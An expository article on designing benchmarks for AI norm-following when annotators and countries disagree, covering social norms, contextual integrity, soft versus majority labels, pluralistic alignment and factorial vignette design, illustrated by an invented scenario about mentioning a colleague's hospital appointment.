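# Evaluating norm-following when annotators and cultures disagree on the right answer

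## Social norms, annotators and contested answer keys

A social norm is a group's shared expectation about what is appropriate in a given situation, such as who may hear a piece of news, how to address a superior, or when to leave a decision to someone else. AI systems that draft emails and pass on messages encounter such norms constantly. Researchers measure how well a system follows them with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with an answer key. Each item is a scenario, a short description of a situation with an act or reply to judge. The key comes from the judgments of people called annotators. Annotators often disagree, so the researchers have to decide what the key should record.

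In an invented scenario, a manager emails to ask why a colleague is absent, and the AI assistant drafting the reply has notes that mention the colleague's hospital appointment. Twenty annotators in each of two countries judge whether the reply may mention the appointment. Sixteen accept the disclosure in country A, compared with only six in country B.

### What makes a rule a social norm

In *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm by what people know and prefer. A rule of behaviour is a social norm in a population if enough members know that it exists and applies to a given type of situation, and prefer to follow it there provided they believe that enough other people follow it (empirical expectations) and that enough other people expect them to follow it (normative expectations). Some people prefer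 to follow it only if they also believe that others may punish a breach, with anything from gossip to ostracism.

The conditional preference separates a norm from a habit. People brush their teeth whatever their neighbours do. But in Bicchieri's example, someone who thinks pay should depend on education would not even ask for a salary on that basis if their co-workers all went by seniority.

A norm in this sense can also differ from personal preference, meaning what one person would want or do whether or not the group expects it. Bicchieri cites a study of landlords in Oregon in the early 1970s. All of them said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would. A norm can survive even when most people privately dislike it, because each of them assumes the others follow it out of conviction. So asking "would you mind?" and asking "what do people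 here expect?" can produce different answer keys, and researchers dispute whether their surveys measure personal preferences or norms.

The definition is relative to a population, so in the hospital scenario the same rule can be a norm in country A and not in country B without anyone in either country being mistaken. The definition also requires only "enough" people, not everyone, so the four annotators in country A who object do not show that country A lacks a norm. Bicchieri writes that the number of dissenters a norm can withstand is an empirical matter and varies from norm to norm.

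Strictly, Bicchieri's definition of a social norm covers only situations where self-interest conflicts with the rule. She classes etiquette, like traffic rules, as a convention, which people follow mainly because they want to do what everyone else does. Work on AI tends to use "norm" more loosely, closer to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, where norms are a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden "for various members in different situations". That definition includes politeness.

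Norms apply to types of situation, so people have to recognise the type before they can apply the norm. A duty to return favours may lapse if the favour was a bribe. In the office scenario, whether to mention the hospital may depend on whether the manager needs the reason to arrange cover. Politeness also matters, since a clipped "out today" could suit a close teammate but annoy a director. The assistant could also defer to the colleague and leave the explanation to them, and whether it should depends on who gets to decide what is shared.

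### Contextual integrity

For disclosure, the dependence on context has a theory of its own. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, which is a different thing from secrecy. According to contextual integrity, a disclosure is appropriate when it fits the norms of its context, and a full description of it gives values for five parameters. In the scenario they are:

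- the subject, whom the information is about: the absent colleague
- the sender: the assistant
- the recipient: the manager
- the information type: a medical appointment
- the transmission principle, the condition under which the information passes: unstated

Transmission principles, the least familiar of the five parameters, include consent, "in confidence", "required by law" and "sold". Changing any one parameter can turn an appropriate flow into a breach. *Understanding Privacy Norms through Web Forms* (Cui, Trimananda and Markopoulou, 2024) gives the example of a financial website that asks new clients for a tax number to verify their identity. Few people would expect the same question when they subscribe to a news site.

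Nissenbaum requires all five values because a description that omits any of them is ambiguous. Two large survey experiments she ran with Kirsten Martin supported the idea that different people may read the same incomplete description differently. She also accepts that these norms vary over time and across cultures, and admits that many of her own examples come from the contemporary United States.

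Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's *Interactive Glossary* gives three possible results of comparing an information flow with existing norms: the flow conforms, it breaches a norm, or no norm covers it. An assistant that searches old notes to answer a manager's question may well fall into the third category. Forty votes alone cannot show whether the annotators are applying an existing norm or making one up on the spot.

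Several current benchmarks build on this theory. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf, because the same item may be appropriate to share with the family group but not with a colleague. Leak rates differed by more than 80 percentage points among agents that were about equally good at finishing their tasks, so competence at the task is a poor guide to discretion. The theory specifies what to describe, but not what people in a given place think of it. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) argues that earlier efforts to train models for contextual privacy mostly checked the output for strings that a language model had listed in advance, and that none were tied to human judgments of what is appropriate to disclose.

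### From votes to an answer key

Evaluations that use human judgment usually ask several annotators about each scenario. The answer most of them choose becomes the gold label, the single answer that counts as correct. A model's majority accuracy is the share of scenarios on which it picks the gold label.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, grants that this makes sense where people largely agree, such as on whether a picture contains a bird. It makes much less sense for a question like "Is this comment toxic?"

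A soft label keeps the whole vote. If n annotators judge a scenario and n_k of them choose answer k, the soft label gives that answer the weight p_k = n_k / n, and the weights add up to 1. The gold label retains only the answer with the largest weight. For the hospital appointment the two come out like this:

| Annotators | Accept | Reject | Soft label (accept, reject) | Majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
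| Country A | 16 | 4 | 0.80, 0.20 | acceptable |
| Country B | 6 | 14 | 0.30, 0.70 | not acceptable |
| Both pooled | 22 | 18 | 0.55, 0.45 | acceptable |

With a single gold label, the answer key marks the disclosure "acceptable", though 70% of the annotators in country B rejected it. A model that withholds the appointment scores zero on this scenario, even if it is drafting email for an office in country B. The label also depends on how many annotators come from each country. If the builder had recruited 40 people in country B instead of 20, and they had voted in the same proportions, only 28 of 60 annotators would have accepted the disclosure and the gold label would have flipped.

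A pooled soft label is only somewhat better, because it doesn't show whether the disagreement is between the countries or within them. The figures would still be 0.55 and 0.45 if each country were split 55 to 45. To show that the countries disagree with each other, the builder has to keep either a separate soft label for each target population (the group whose judgments the benchmark claims to represent) or every vote with a record of who cast it.

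Gold labels can hide disagreement among annotators. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and had three native speakers of each dialect mark the comments in it as sexist or not. Under a majority vote, a comment that two of three annotators call sexist counts the same as one that all three do, and a model that agrees with the third annotator is marked wrong. The models made more errors on the comments that had divided the annotators. The general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Terra and a group of smaller Arabic models that the researchers had trained for the task got fairly close overall scores, which hid a difference that matters when choosing a content moderator. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged too much, including religious advice about modest dress, while the smaller models missed sexism that was only implied.

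### Where the disagreement comes from

The 18 votes against the pooled label could have four sources: carelessness, missing context, differences between people within a society, and differences between societies.

Carelessness covers the annotator who misreads the question, clicks the wrong button or hurries through to collect the fee. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat labelling as a kind of measurement and write the label that annotator i gives to item j on occasion t as

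Y_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Here μ_j is the item's true label, β_j the error that comes from a difficult or ambiguous item, ρ_i the annotator's stable tendencies, and σ_ijt whatever changes from one occasion to the next, such as tiredness or distraction. Momentary lapses fall under σ and become visible when the same person answers the same item differently another day. Carelessness that persists every day falls under ρ. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement, cites an experiment in which annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. These contradictions need not all be due to carelessness, since someone who is torn over the hospital appointment may honestly lean the other way a week later.

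Carelessness doesn't seem to explain most disagreement between people either. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) report an analysis of two datasets in which people compared answers from AI models. Annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and according to the analysis, fewer than a quarter of those cases were pure error.

The scenario does not specify the transmission principle, which is the kind of missing context Nissenbaum warns about. One annotator imagines that the colleague asked the office to pass the news on, while another imagines that the colleague mentioned it in confidence. They vote differently even though they may hold the same norm. Adding a sentence to the scenario would resolve their disagreement, but it would not resolve the other kinds.

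Even when every detail is filled in, people in one society may still disagree because they differ in age, faith, experience and moral outlook. Bazaid and Zubiaga describe an earlier Arabic dataset in which three annotators, who differed in gender and self-reported religiosity, also differed systematically in their judgments of misogyny. In a Chicago study of tweets from vulnerable communities, student annotators saw less aggression than members of those communities did. More careful annotation would change little in these cases, because the votes already accurately reflect what different people think.

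The invented votes are meant to suggest a difference between societies, with most of country A on one side and most of country B on the other. Real data rarely divide so cleanly. Bazaid and Zubiaga first recruited by country of residence alone and got some participants whose answers diverged markedly from the rest, so they then required nationality, birthplace and residence to match. Each annotator judged only comments in their own dialect, so the dataset cannot yet be used to compare how Saudis and Moroccans would judge the same comment. Nationality may not be the main influence on these judgments. Xu and Jurgens cite work in which moral values influenced what people found offensive more than geographic or cultural background did.

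The sources of disagreement can also combine. Annotators in country B may assume that medical news reaches an office in confidence, while those in country A assume that the colleague wanted the manager to know. Part of the 50-point gap would then come from how each group fills in the missing detail, and the gap would shrink once the scenario supplied it. Agreement statistics can't separate these sources either, because they measure only how much more often annotators agree than they would by chance.

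### From noise to information

For a long time, researchers treated all four sources as one nuisance. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method, which many later methods build on, assumes each item has one hidden true label and uses the votes to estimate how error-prone each annotator is. That is reasonable if a true label exists. But if the model pools annotators from countries A and B, it allows only one answer about the hospital appointment, and annotators from the country whose answer it rejects will tend to look unreliable.

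Aroyo and Welty's *Truth Is a Lie* (2015) is the best-known attack on this habit. They had asked crowds of paid workers which medical relation a sentence expresses between two terms. When a sentence stated plainly that antibiotics are the first treatment for typhus, everyone chose "treats". Workers split over another sentence, which said that, while antibiotics were scarce, DDT was used against the insects that spread typhus. Their disagreement measured how unclear that sentence was about what antibiotics do. "Disagreement is not noise but signal", they wrote, and they replaced the single label with the number of votes for each relation, which is effectively a soft label. They also found that longer and stricter instructions removed disagreement without improving the data, because workers had to make choices they did not believe in.

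Aroyo and Welty still screened out bad work by marking workers as low quality if they kept disagreeing with the crowd and did not generally agree with any other worker. They report that their measures were more than 90% effective. A like-minded minority can pass this test because its members agree with each other, but the test might mark the only person from country B in a pool of annotators from country A as low quality, which is a drawback for a benchmark of norms.

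Plank gave the newer view its usual name, human label variation, which refers to plausible differences in labelling rather than mistakes. She preferred "variation" because "disagreement" suggests that only one side can be right, and she kept "error" for slips of attention. She also pointed out that most papers proposing new methods for learning from variation still tested them against gold labels. By 2025, Plank and two co-authors went further in the paper on noise and signal. They wanted to preserve variation as a record of the range of human values, whether or not it improves a model.

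Practice has changed more slowly. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 and concluded that the search for a single truth still prevails, with statistical models that wrongly treat cultural differences as random error. The review also gives a reason to be wary of agreement, because crowd workers frequently report that clients disapprove of subjective answers and that departing from the instructions can cost them their pay. Some of the unanimous votes in existing answer keys may partly reflect this pressure.

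## Deciding what counts as the right answer

A benchmark's builder has to decide what the answer key represents before anyone judges a scenario. It could be the majority verdict, the share of people who accept the act, what people believe their society approves of, one user's preference, a law or expert ruling, or a set of defensible answers. An assistant that mentions the hospital appointment passes under some of these targets and fails under others.

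### Six targets for one scenario

The majority verdict at least gives a single answer. An assistant has to either mention the appointment in its draft or leave it out, however the votes are split. Xu and colleagues, who otherwise want to preserve disagreement, compare such situations to a court, where the judges issue one binding ruling by majority vote and record their dissents. A benchmark could likewise score models against the majority and publish the votes.

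Often, though, the majority is small or there isn't one. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) reports that no answer has more than 60% support in 56.8% of the question-country pairs in GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey answers from many countries. Taking the majority may also discard useful information. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate AI replies, then trained models on the ratings. Training on every rating reduced toxic output about 53% more than training on majority votes. Part of that gain may come from having more data, since each reply had about three ratings and a vote turns them into one.

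The soft label is the share of people who accept, 0.80 in country A and 0.30 in country B. A model that estimates 0.75 for country A is close to this target, while an estimate of 0.99 is too high, although both get the majority view right. The drawback is that the share describes how people divide but doesn't determine what the assistant should do about it.

What people believe their society approves of comes closest to Bicchieri's normative expectations. Suppose the builder also asks each annotator whether most people in their country would approve of the disclosure, and only nine of 20 in country A and four of 20 in country B say yes. Most of country A then accepts the disclosure while believing that others don't, much like the Oregon landlords. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) asked 200 people in five countries both what they would do and what was socially appropriate.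 The gap between the two answers ran in opposite directions in different countries, so a builder can't convert one into the other with a fixed correction. An answer key based on perceived approval can also perpetuate a norm that most people privately dislike.

A single user's preference is the natural target for a personal assistant, but it is hard to infer from a norm. In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) took 60 scenarios from PrivacyLens, a benchmark that classes each as a breach of privacy norms. They showed 169 people in the United States nine versions of each message, from vague and anonymous to detailed with names. People rejected all nine versions in 13% of the 1,650 sets of answers, accepted all nine in 15%, and accepted only some in the rest. Two people who judged the same scenario from the same role agreed on only 59% of the versions on average, when coin flips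 would have given 50%.

Evaluators also have to decide whose preference counts. Here the user is the person answering the manager, but the news is about the absent colleague. Guo and colleagues argue that users should not be the sole authority when an agent handles another person's information.

A law or an expert ruling provides an answer key that people can read and dispute. Suppose the company handbook says that only the personnel department may pass on health information. The disclosure then breaks the rule in both countries, even though 22 of the 40 annotators accept it. Some benchmarks combine this kind of key with the majority verdict. For one set of questions in *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models* (2025), the key is the majority view of five PhD-level raters who were told to apply American legal and social norms.

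Finally, the key can list every defensible answer. If the builder counts a verdict as defensible once a quarter of annotators support it, mentioning the appointment passes in both countries. With a threshold of one third, it would fail in country B, so the builder has to justify the threshold. This target also fits permissions better than the others. The 16 annotators in country A said only that the reply *may* mention the appointment, and many of them would probably accept a reply that left it out. That reply would count as wrong under a key with only one correct act. To avoid this, the builder has to ask annotators about both replies.

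An assistant that always mentions the appointment gets these results:

| Target | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority verdict | pass | fail |
| Share who accept | too high by 0.20 | too high by 0.70 |
| Believed approval (supposed votes) | fail | fail |
| One user's preference | pass for 16 of 20 people | pass for 6 of 20 people |
| Company rule (supposed) | fail | fail |
| Defensible answers (25% support) | pass | pass |

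### How the question selects the target

A builder who has chosen a target can still miss it by asking annotators the wrong question. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of collecting labels. Descriptive annotation encourages annotators to use their own judgment, so the labels work like a survey of their beliefs. Prescriptive annotation asks them to set that judgment aside and apply one belief that the builder has written into guidelines. Prescriptive annotation suits targets set by a law or company rule, while descriptive annotation suits targets based on votes, preferences or beliefs about society.

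To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had all of them label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement as a plain percentage and with Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among a group of annotators and corrects for chance. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

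| Question | Guidance | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | none | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Annotators given only a short definition were asked a question that sounds like a request to apply a rule, but without a detailed rule they seem to have fallen back on their own views. They agreed as little as the annotators asked for their feelings, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts divided their members. A benchmark that asks "Is this disclosure appropriate?" and adds a one-line definition is probably collecting opinions, even if its builder meant to measure something else.

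Low agreement has a different meaning under each approach. In prescriptive work, it shows that the annotators misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have gaps, and the builder should fix either problem. In descriptive work, it may be the finding. High agreement also needs careful interpretation. A kappa of 0.78 shows that people can apply the same guidelines consistently, but not that anyone outside the study shares the belief in them. Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach better in general, but they warn against leaving the choice open, because the resulting labels neither capture the range of beliefs properly nor reflect one belief consistently.

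Builders also choose whether to ask annotators for facts or for a judgment. A builder might think it safer to ask only whether certain features are present and then apply the rule by computer. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, compared the two approaches using four invented codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, 20 people labeled each of 2,000 images or texts in each of two conditions. In one, people said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted any "yes" as a violation. In the other, people read the rule and said whether the item broke it.

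The questions about features produced more violations, although the two procedures should logically give the same answer. The difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. The two procedures gave significantly different results for up to 63% of the meals that divided people most. Telling the first group what the judgments were for did not remove the gap, and neither the order of the questions nor asking about compliance instead of violation explained it. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could harm someone, whereas a mistaken description does little harm.

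Models trained on the feature labels also found too many violations when the researchers tested them against people's direct judgments. Their accuracy fell as much as it does when 20 to 40% of the training labels are corrupted. The participants all came from one crowdsourcing platform, and the rules were simple. The gap also varied too much between settings for a builder to correct for it by subtracting a standard amount.

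A disclosure benchmark can easily make this mistake. If the builder asks whether the draft reveals health information, nearly all 40 annotators will say yes. Adding the rule that revealing health information is a breach then fails the draft in both countries, against the direct judgment of 22 people. (Balagopalan and colleagues use "descriptive" for the questions about features, and by their definition both of Röttger's approaches are descriptive. The word alone doesn't say which question a dataset's annotators answered.)

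### Whether surveys and statutes can stand in for norms

Some critics think most of these targets fail to capture the norm at all. *Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models* (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2025) reviews nine works that apply contextual integrity to language models and concludes that all nine measured proxies for privacy norms, such as statutes or crowdsourced preferences, and treated those proxies as the truth.

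They argue against relying on statutes because an act can be legal and still violate a norm. For example, photographing a stranger on a train may be legal but still violate the stranger's privacy. They argue against relying on crowdsourced preferences with the example of American doctors, who must report certain diseases to the authorities. Many people may find this inappropriate because it breaks confidentiality, yet it serves public health. They also quote Nissenbaum's warning that norms may reveal "the oppressive victories of some interests over others". Contextual integrity therefore includes an ethical test of any information flow that breaks with existing norms. None of the nine works applied this test, which covers first who gains and who loses, then how the flow affects values such as justice, and finally whether it serves the purposes of its context, such as health or education.

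Bicchieri defines norms partly by people's expectations, so a survey of those expectations is more than a proxy for the norm. Kirsten Martin's account of privacy supports a similar conclusion. *Taste for Privacy* (2026) summarises her view as saying that privacy norms are a kind of social contract, and that a violation is an information flow that breaks it. It would be odd to work out the terms of that contract without asking the people who are party to it.

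The reply works only for some questions. Guo and colleagues asked "Would you feel comfortable?", which elicits a preference, so the critics are right about that question. "What do people here expect?" is much closer to a question about the norm. In one of the nine works, eight annotators did rate disclosures by the population's expectations instead of their own preferences, and Shvartzshnaider and Duddu still faulted it. Eight people is a very small sample, but adding annotators could fix that.

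Part of the criticism is correct, because no survey can show that an existing norm is a good one. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept surveys as a starting point and propose that academics, government representatives and industry professionals then deliberate. This would take account of reasons as well as votes, but the answer key would also depend on who is on the panel, and the absent colleague may have no more say there than in a survey.

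### Three forms of pluralism

The choice of target also depends on what a model should do when people disagree. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) defines three ways a model can be pluralistic, meaning that it represents a range of human values.

An Overton-pluralistic model responds to a question x with all the reasonable answers to it, a set called the window W(x). The name comes from the Overton window, which in political science is the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. Such an assistant would tell its user that some people would mention the appointment and others wouldn't, and might offer a draft of each. Someone has to decide where the window ends, and if it is too wide, the model gives weak positions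 the same standing as strong ones.

A steerable model should answer a question from the perspective it is given. If the user specifies that the office is in country B, for example, the assistant leaves the appointment out. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels invite stereotypes, and treating country B as having a single view would ignore the six of its 20 annotators who would have mentioned the appointment.

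A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. In the notation of Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, the aim is

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where P_M is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, and P_H is the share of people in group g who give it. In country A, the assistant would mention the appointment in 80% of its drafts.

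Wu and Bodhwani add that a claim to be pluralistic means little unless it specifies whose judgments define success, whether that is a whole population, a country or a subgroup. They found 29 papers that specified both the form of pluralism and whose judgments counted. Some papers covered more than one combination of the two, for a total of 38, of which 18 were distributional, 16 steerable and only four Overton.

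### What matching a population does for individuals

The most studied form has an odd consequence. Suppose a population splits 60 to 40 on a question, and a model answers "yes" to a random 60% of users and "no" to the rest. It matches the population perfectly. But a user who would say yes gets that answer with probability 0.6, and a user who would say no gets theirs with probability 0.4. The share of users who get the answer they would have given is

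0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

A model that always said "yes" would agree with 60% of users. If a share p of users would say yes, random matching, where the model says "yes" with probability p, agrees with p² + (1 − p)² of them, which is never more than the majority answer achieves. For the hospital appointment, random matching agrees with 68% of people in country A, compared with 80% for always disclosing, and with 58% in country B, compared with 70% for always withholding. It would also lead the assistant to reveal one colleague's appointment and withhold another's for no reason related to either colleague.

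*Express Your Doubts* (2025) makes a related argument. If 10% of people think the Earth is flat and a model samples its answers in proportion to opinion, about 10% of its users will get the answer that the Earth is flat. Because the variety appears only across conversations, each user gets one view, stated with full confidence, and learns nothing of the others. This would be a defect even if every view were legitimate. A model that describes how opinion is divided avoids the problem.

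An accurate total can also hide errors about groups. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case in which a model reverses the opinions of two equally large groups and still matches the combined population exactly. Here, a model that put acceptance at 0.30 in country A and 0.80 in country B would likewise get the pooled figure of 0.55 exactly right. Even correct figures for each country would not show what this particular colleague wants. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (2025), 13 models and 677 people rated how private 250 texts were. The models approximated the overall human view well, but the researchers caution against relying on them for such a personal judgment.

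The soft label is still a good target when the goal is to measure what people think. Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism for simulating populations and trying out surveys, but they say it may not suit settings that need tight control, such as customer support. A benchmark can therefore score a model's estimate of how many people would accept a disclosure separately from what the assistant does with that estimate. For example, if an assistant estimates that only 30% of people in country B would accept disclosure of the appointment, it can leave the appointment out every time.

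The rule for acting need not be a simple majority either. The assistant can supply a reason later but cannot take back a disclosure, so a builder might require 90% acceptance before counting disclosure as right. Silence would then be correct in both countries. *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models* similarly suggests that when people's opinions diverge, it may be best for a model not to act.

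### When the majority is prejudiced

Suppose the appointment is at an HIV clinic, and 16 of 20 annotators say the manager should know because they wrongly think the colleague is a danger to the office. An assistant gets full marks under the majority verdict if it exposes the colleague, and under distributional matching if it does so 80% of the time. Sorensen and colleagues concede that a model that matches a population will repeat common opinions more often, even harmful ones. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) adds that structural inequality often shapes the distribution of opinion, so copying that distribution may reproduce existing exclusions.

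One defence is that measuring a norm isn't the same as endorsing it. An assistant has to know about a prejudice to protect anyone from it, and a benchmark can fairly test whether a model predicts what people in a country would say. But this defence fails once a developer treats the score as a measure of good conduct rather than knowledge, or trains a model to raise it.

Another remedy, suggested by Sorensen and colleagues, is to exclude unreasonable answers before matching the rest. This would deal with the HIV case, but it gives power to whoever decides which answers are unreasonable, and experts have prejudices too. All five raters in the physical-world benchmark worked or studied at American universities.

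The makeup of the majority is also worth checking. Men in the study by Ali and colleagues rated the same AI replies 18% less toxic than women did, so whether a borderline reply is judged toxic could depend on the mix of raters. The 599 annotators for *PrivacyAlign* lived in more than 20 countries, but all were fluent in English. The researchers warn that an agent trained on the annotators' judgments may underweight the expectations of people from underrepresented backgrounds. A different sample might not produce the same prejudiced majority, but it would not correct for a prejudice that the whole population shares.

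A builder can also count strength of feeling as well as heads. Sorensen and colleagues describe "jury-pluralistic" benchmarks, which record how good each member of a chosen jury finds a reply and combine the ratings with a formula. If u_i is the rating from person i and n is the number of people, one family of formulas is

w_α = ((1/n) Σ u_i^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

for any α of 0 or more except 1, where the formula becomes the geometric mean. At α = 0 it is the ordinary average. As α grows, the people who are worst off count for more, and in the limit only the lowest rating matters.

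Suppose the 16 people in country A who accept the disclosure rate it 1.0 and rate silence 0.6 because it is slightly inconvenient. The four who object rate the disclosure 0.1 and silence 1.0. The disclosure has the higher average rating, 0.82 to 0.68, but silence has the higher minimum rating, 0.6 to 0.1. Xu and colleagues propose a related measure, minority regret, which is how much worse off a minority is than it would be with a model aligned to its own preferences.

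These calculations require ratings, not yes-or-no votes, so the builder has to collect them. One person's 0.1 may not mean the same as another's. Choosing α is also a moral judgment. If nobody on the jury minds disclosing a colleague's HIV status, no value of α will protect that colleague, which is a reason to include people whom such a disclosure could harm.

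## Writing scenarios about disclosure, politeness and deference

Once the builder has decided what the answer key represents, each scenario has to give annotators enough detail to judge. When people disagree about a single story like the hospital email, the builder can't tell which detail they are reacting to. To find out, survey researchers use factorial vignettes. They write one short story with several blanks, list possible values for each blank, and have people judge the combinations.

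### Crossing the details

The five parameters of contextual integrity supply ready-made blanks for a story about disclosure. Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity*, used them to survey Americans about internet-connected household devices. They chose these values:

| Blank | Number of values | Examples |
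|---|---|---|
| Sender | 8 | door lock, refrigerator, fitness tracker |
| Recipient | 8 | owner's doctor, manufacturer, local police |
| Information | 9 | location, eating habits, audio recordings |
| Condition | 13 | with the owner's consent, for advertising, none |
| Subject | 1 | the owner |

The values can be combined in 8 × 8 × 9 × 13 = 7,488 ways. Apthorpe and colleagues dropped the combinations that made little sense for existing devices, such as a refrigerator reporting its owner's heart rate, which left 3,840.

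No one could rate every question, so the researchers split them into 48 sets of 80. Each set covered one device and one kind of information, and each respondent got one set at random. For instance, someone assigned the fitness tracker and exercise data rated how acceptable it was for the tracker to send that data to a doctor, the police and other recipients under each condition. The ratings ran from −2 (completely unacceptable) to 2 (completely acceptable). After removing 269 people who failed an attention check, the researchers had 1,731 respondents and an average of about 37 answers per question. The survey cost $2,800 and took less than six hours.

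The researchers advertised the study as a "Home Technology Survey" to avoid attracting people who were already worried about privacy. They asked the questions with no condition first, so that mentions of consent or advertising couldn't influence those answers. They also had five workers talk through the survey aloud as they took it, then reworded the questions those workers misunderstood.

Recipients and conditions affected the ratings much more than devices and kinds of information did. Average ratings ranged from −1.53 to 1.38 across pairs of recipient and condition, but only from −0.87 to −0.23 across pairs of device and information. Some of this difference may come from the design, because each respondent compared all the recipients side by side but saw only one device. The owner's consent was the only condition that brought the average rating above zero for every recipient. When the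 information was used for advertising, the average was below −1.2 for every recipient. A promise of anonymity made a significant difference in fewer than 10% of comparisons.

Crossing factors also reveals when the effect of one depends on another. People objected less to a refrigerator reporting its owner's eating habits (−0.35) than to any other device doing so (−0.53 or lower). A builder who had tested eating habits with only one device would have missed this difference.

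Averages are the weak point of a benchmark of contested norms because they can hide disagreement. An average of 0 could mean that everyone is neutral, or that half of the respondents find the disclosure completely acceptable and half find it completely unacceptable. The builder should therefore keep the count for each rating as a soft label.

The hospital scenario needs a much smaller design. Three recipients (manager, teammate, client), three conditions (the colleague agreed, the colleague asked for discretion, nothing was stated) and four levels of detail make 36 scenarios. At 20 judgments per scenario, each country must supply 720 judgments. If one annotator can judge 12 scenarios before getting tired, the builder needs 60 annotators in each country.

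### What annotators fill in for themselves

The "nothing stated" condition is useful as a baseline. As the only version of a scenario it can mislead badly. Suppose people in both countries hold exactly the same norm: 90% accept the disclosure if the colleague agreed to it, and 10% accept it if the colleague asked for discretion. The original scenario leaves this open, so annotators guess. If a share q of them guess that the colleague agreed, the share who accept is

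0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q

The 0.80 in country A then requires q = 0.875, and the 0.30 in country B requires q = 0.25. So the entire 50-point gap could come from different guesses about the office, even if both countries share the same norm. Asking again with the condition stated in the scenario would show whether it does.

Missing context may explain a disagreement in *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants* (Ghalebikesabi, Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 2024), which tests AI assistants that fill in web forms. For the study, eight people judged 51 types of personal information against 14 kinds of form, 714 pairs in all. One of them answered that an American credit card application does not need a social security number. That contradicts common practice, but the researchers concede that it is technically correct, since non-citizens can provide other identification.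 They treat the case as a sign of how hard norms are to establish. However, the annotators judged each form without a particular applicant in mind. Specifying a citizen, or someone who had just moved to the country, would probably have resolved the disagreement.

Annotators can also disagree because they interpret a word in the question differently. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues asked separately whether each item was "necessary", meaning that the form can't achieve its purpose without it, and whether it was "relevant", meaning that some forms of this kind might request it. A birthday is relevant to a loyalty program that sends birthday vouchers but isn't necessary for joining. If the only question had been "Is it appropriate to share this?", some annotators would probably have read "appropriate" as "necessary" and others as "relevant".

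Some disputes on the forms don't seem to be misunderstandings. Annotators also disagreed about credit history, which the researchers attributed to cultural differences in how sensitive people consider personal finances. More context might not lead those annotators to agree.

The same set of forms includes two scenarios that differ in only one detail. In one, somebody buys a piece of art for more than $10,000 in cash, and in the other for $8,000. American rules require a tax identification number for the larger purchase, so the answer changes with the price. Pairs like this show whether annotators, and later the model, respond to the detail that matters.

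A scenario can also include too much detail. If it specifies that the colleague agreed to the disclosure, annotators have little left to judge. NormAd, a 2024 benchmark of etiquette stories from 75 countries, addressed this by giving models graded amounts of context. A builder can do the same with annotators and see how much each added detail changes their votes.

### Why one yes-or-no question is too few

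A complete scenario can still test only one reply. Guo and colleagues instead showed people nine versions of a message, made by crossing three levels of detail with three levels of identifiability. In one scenario, someone tells a mutual friend about a survivor of domestic violence. The mildest message is "A friend of mine is settling into a healthier daily routine." The most revealing one calls her Emily and mentions the park where she jogs, the support group she went to and her first therapy session. A language model wrote the two extreme versions first and then the ones in between, which helped keep the tone constant.

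People usually accepted some of the nine versions but not all, so asking about only one version would not have shown at what point they stopped accepting them.

Each participant judged ten scenarios from one position: as the sender of the message, its recipient or the person it was about. In half of the conditions a human sent the message, and in the other half the sender's AI agent sent it automatically. Neither the participant's role nor the use of AI significantly changed how much people accepted overall, but both changed what they objected to. Recipients minded identifying details less than senders did when the news concerned a third person, and they minded extra detail less when senders shared news about themselves.

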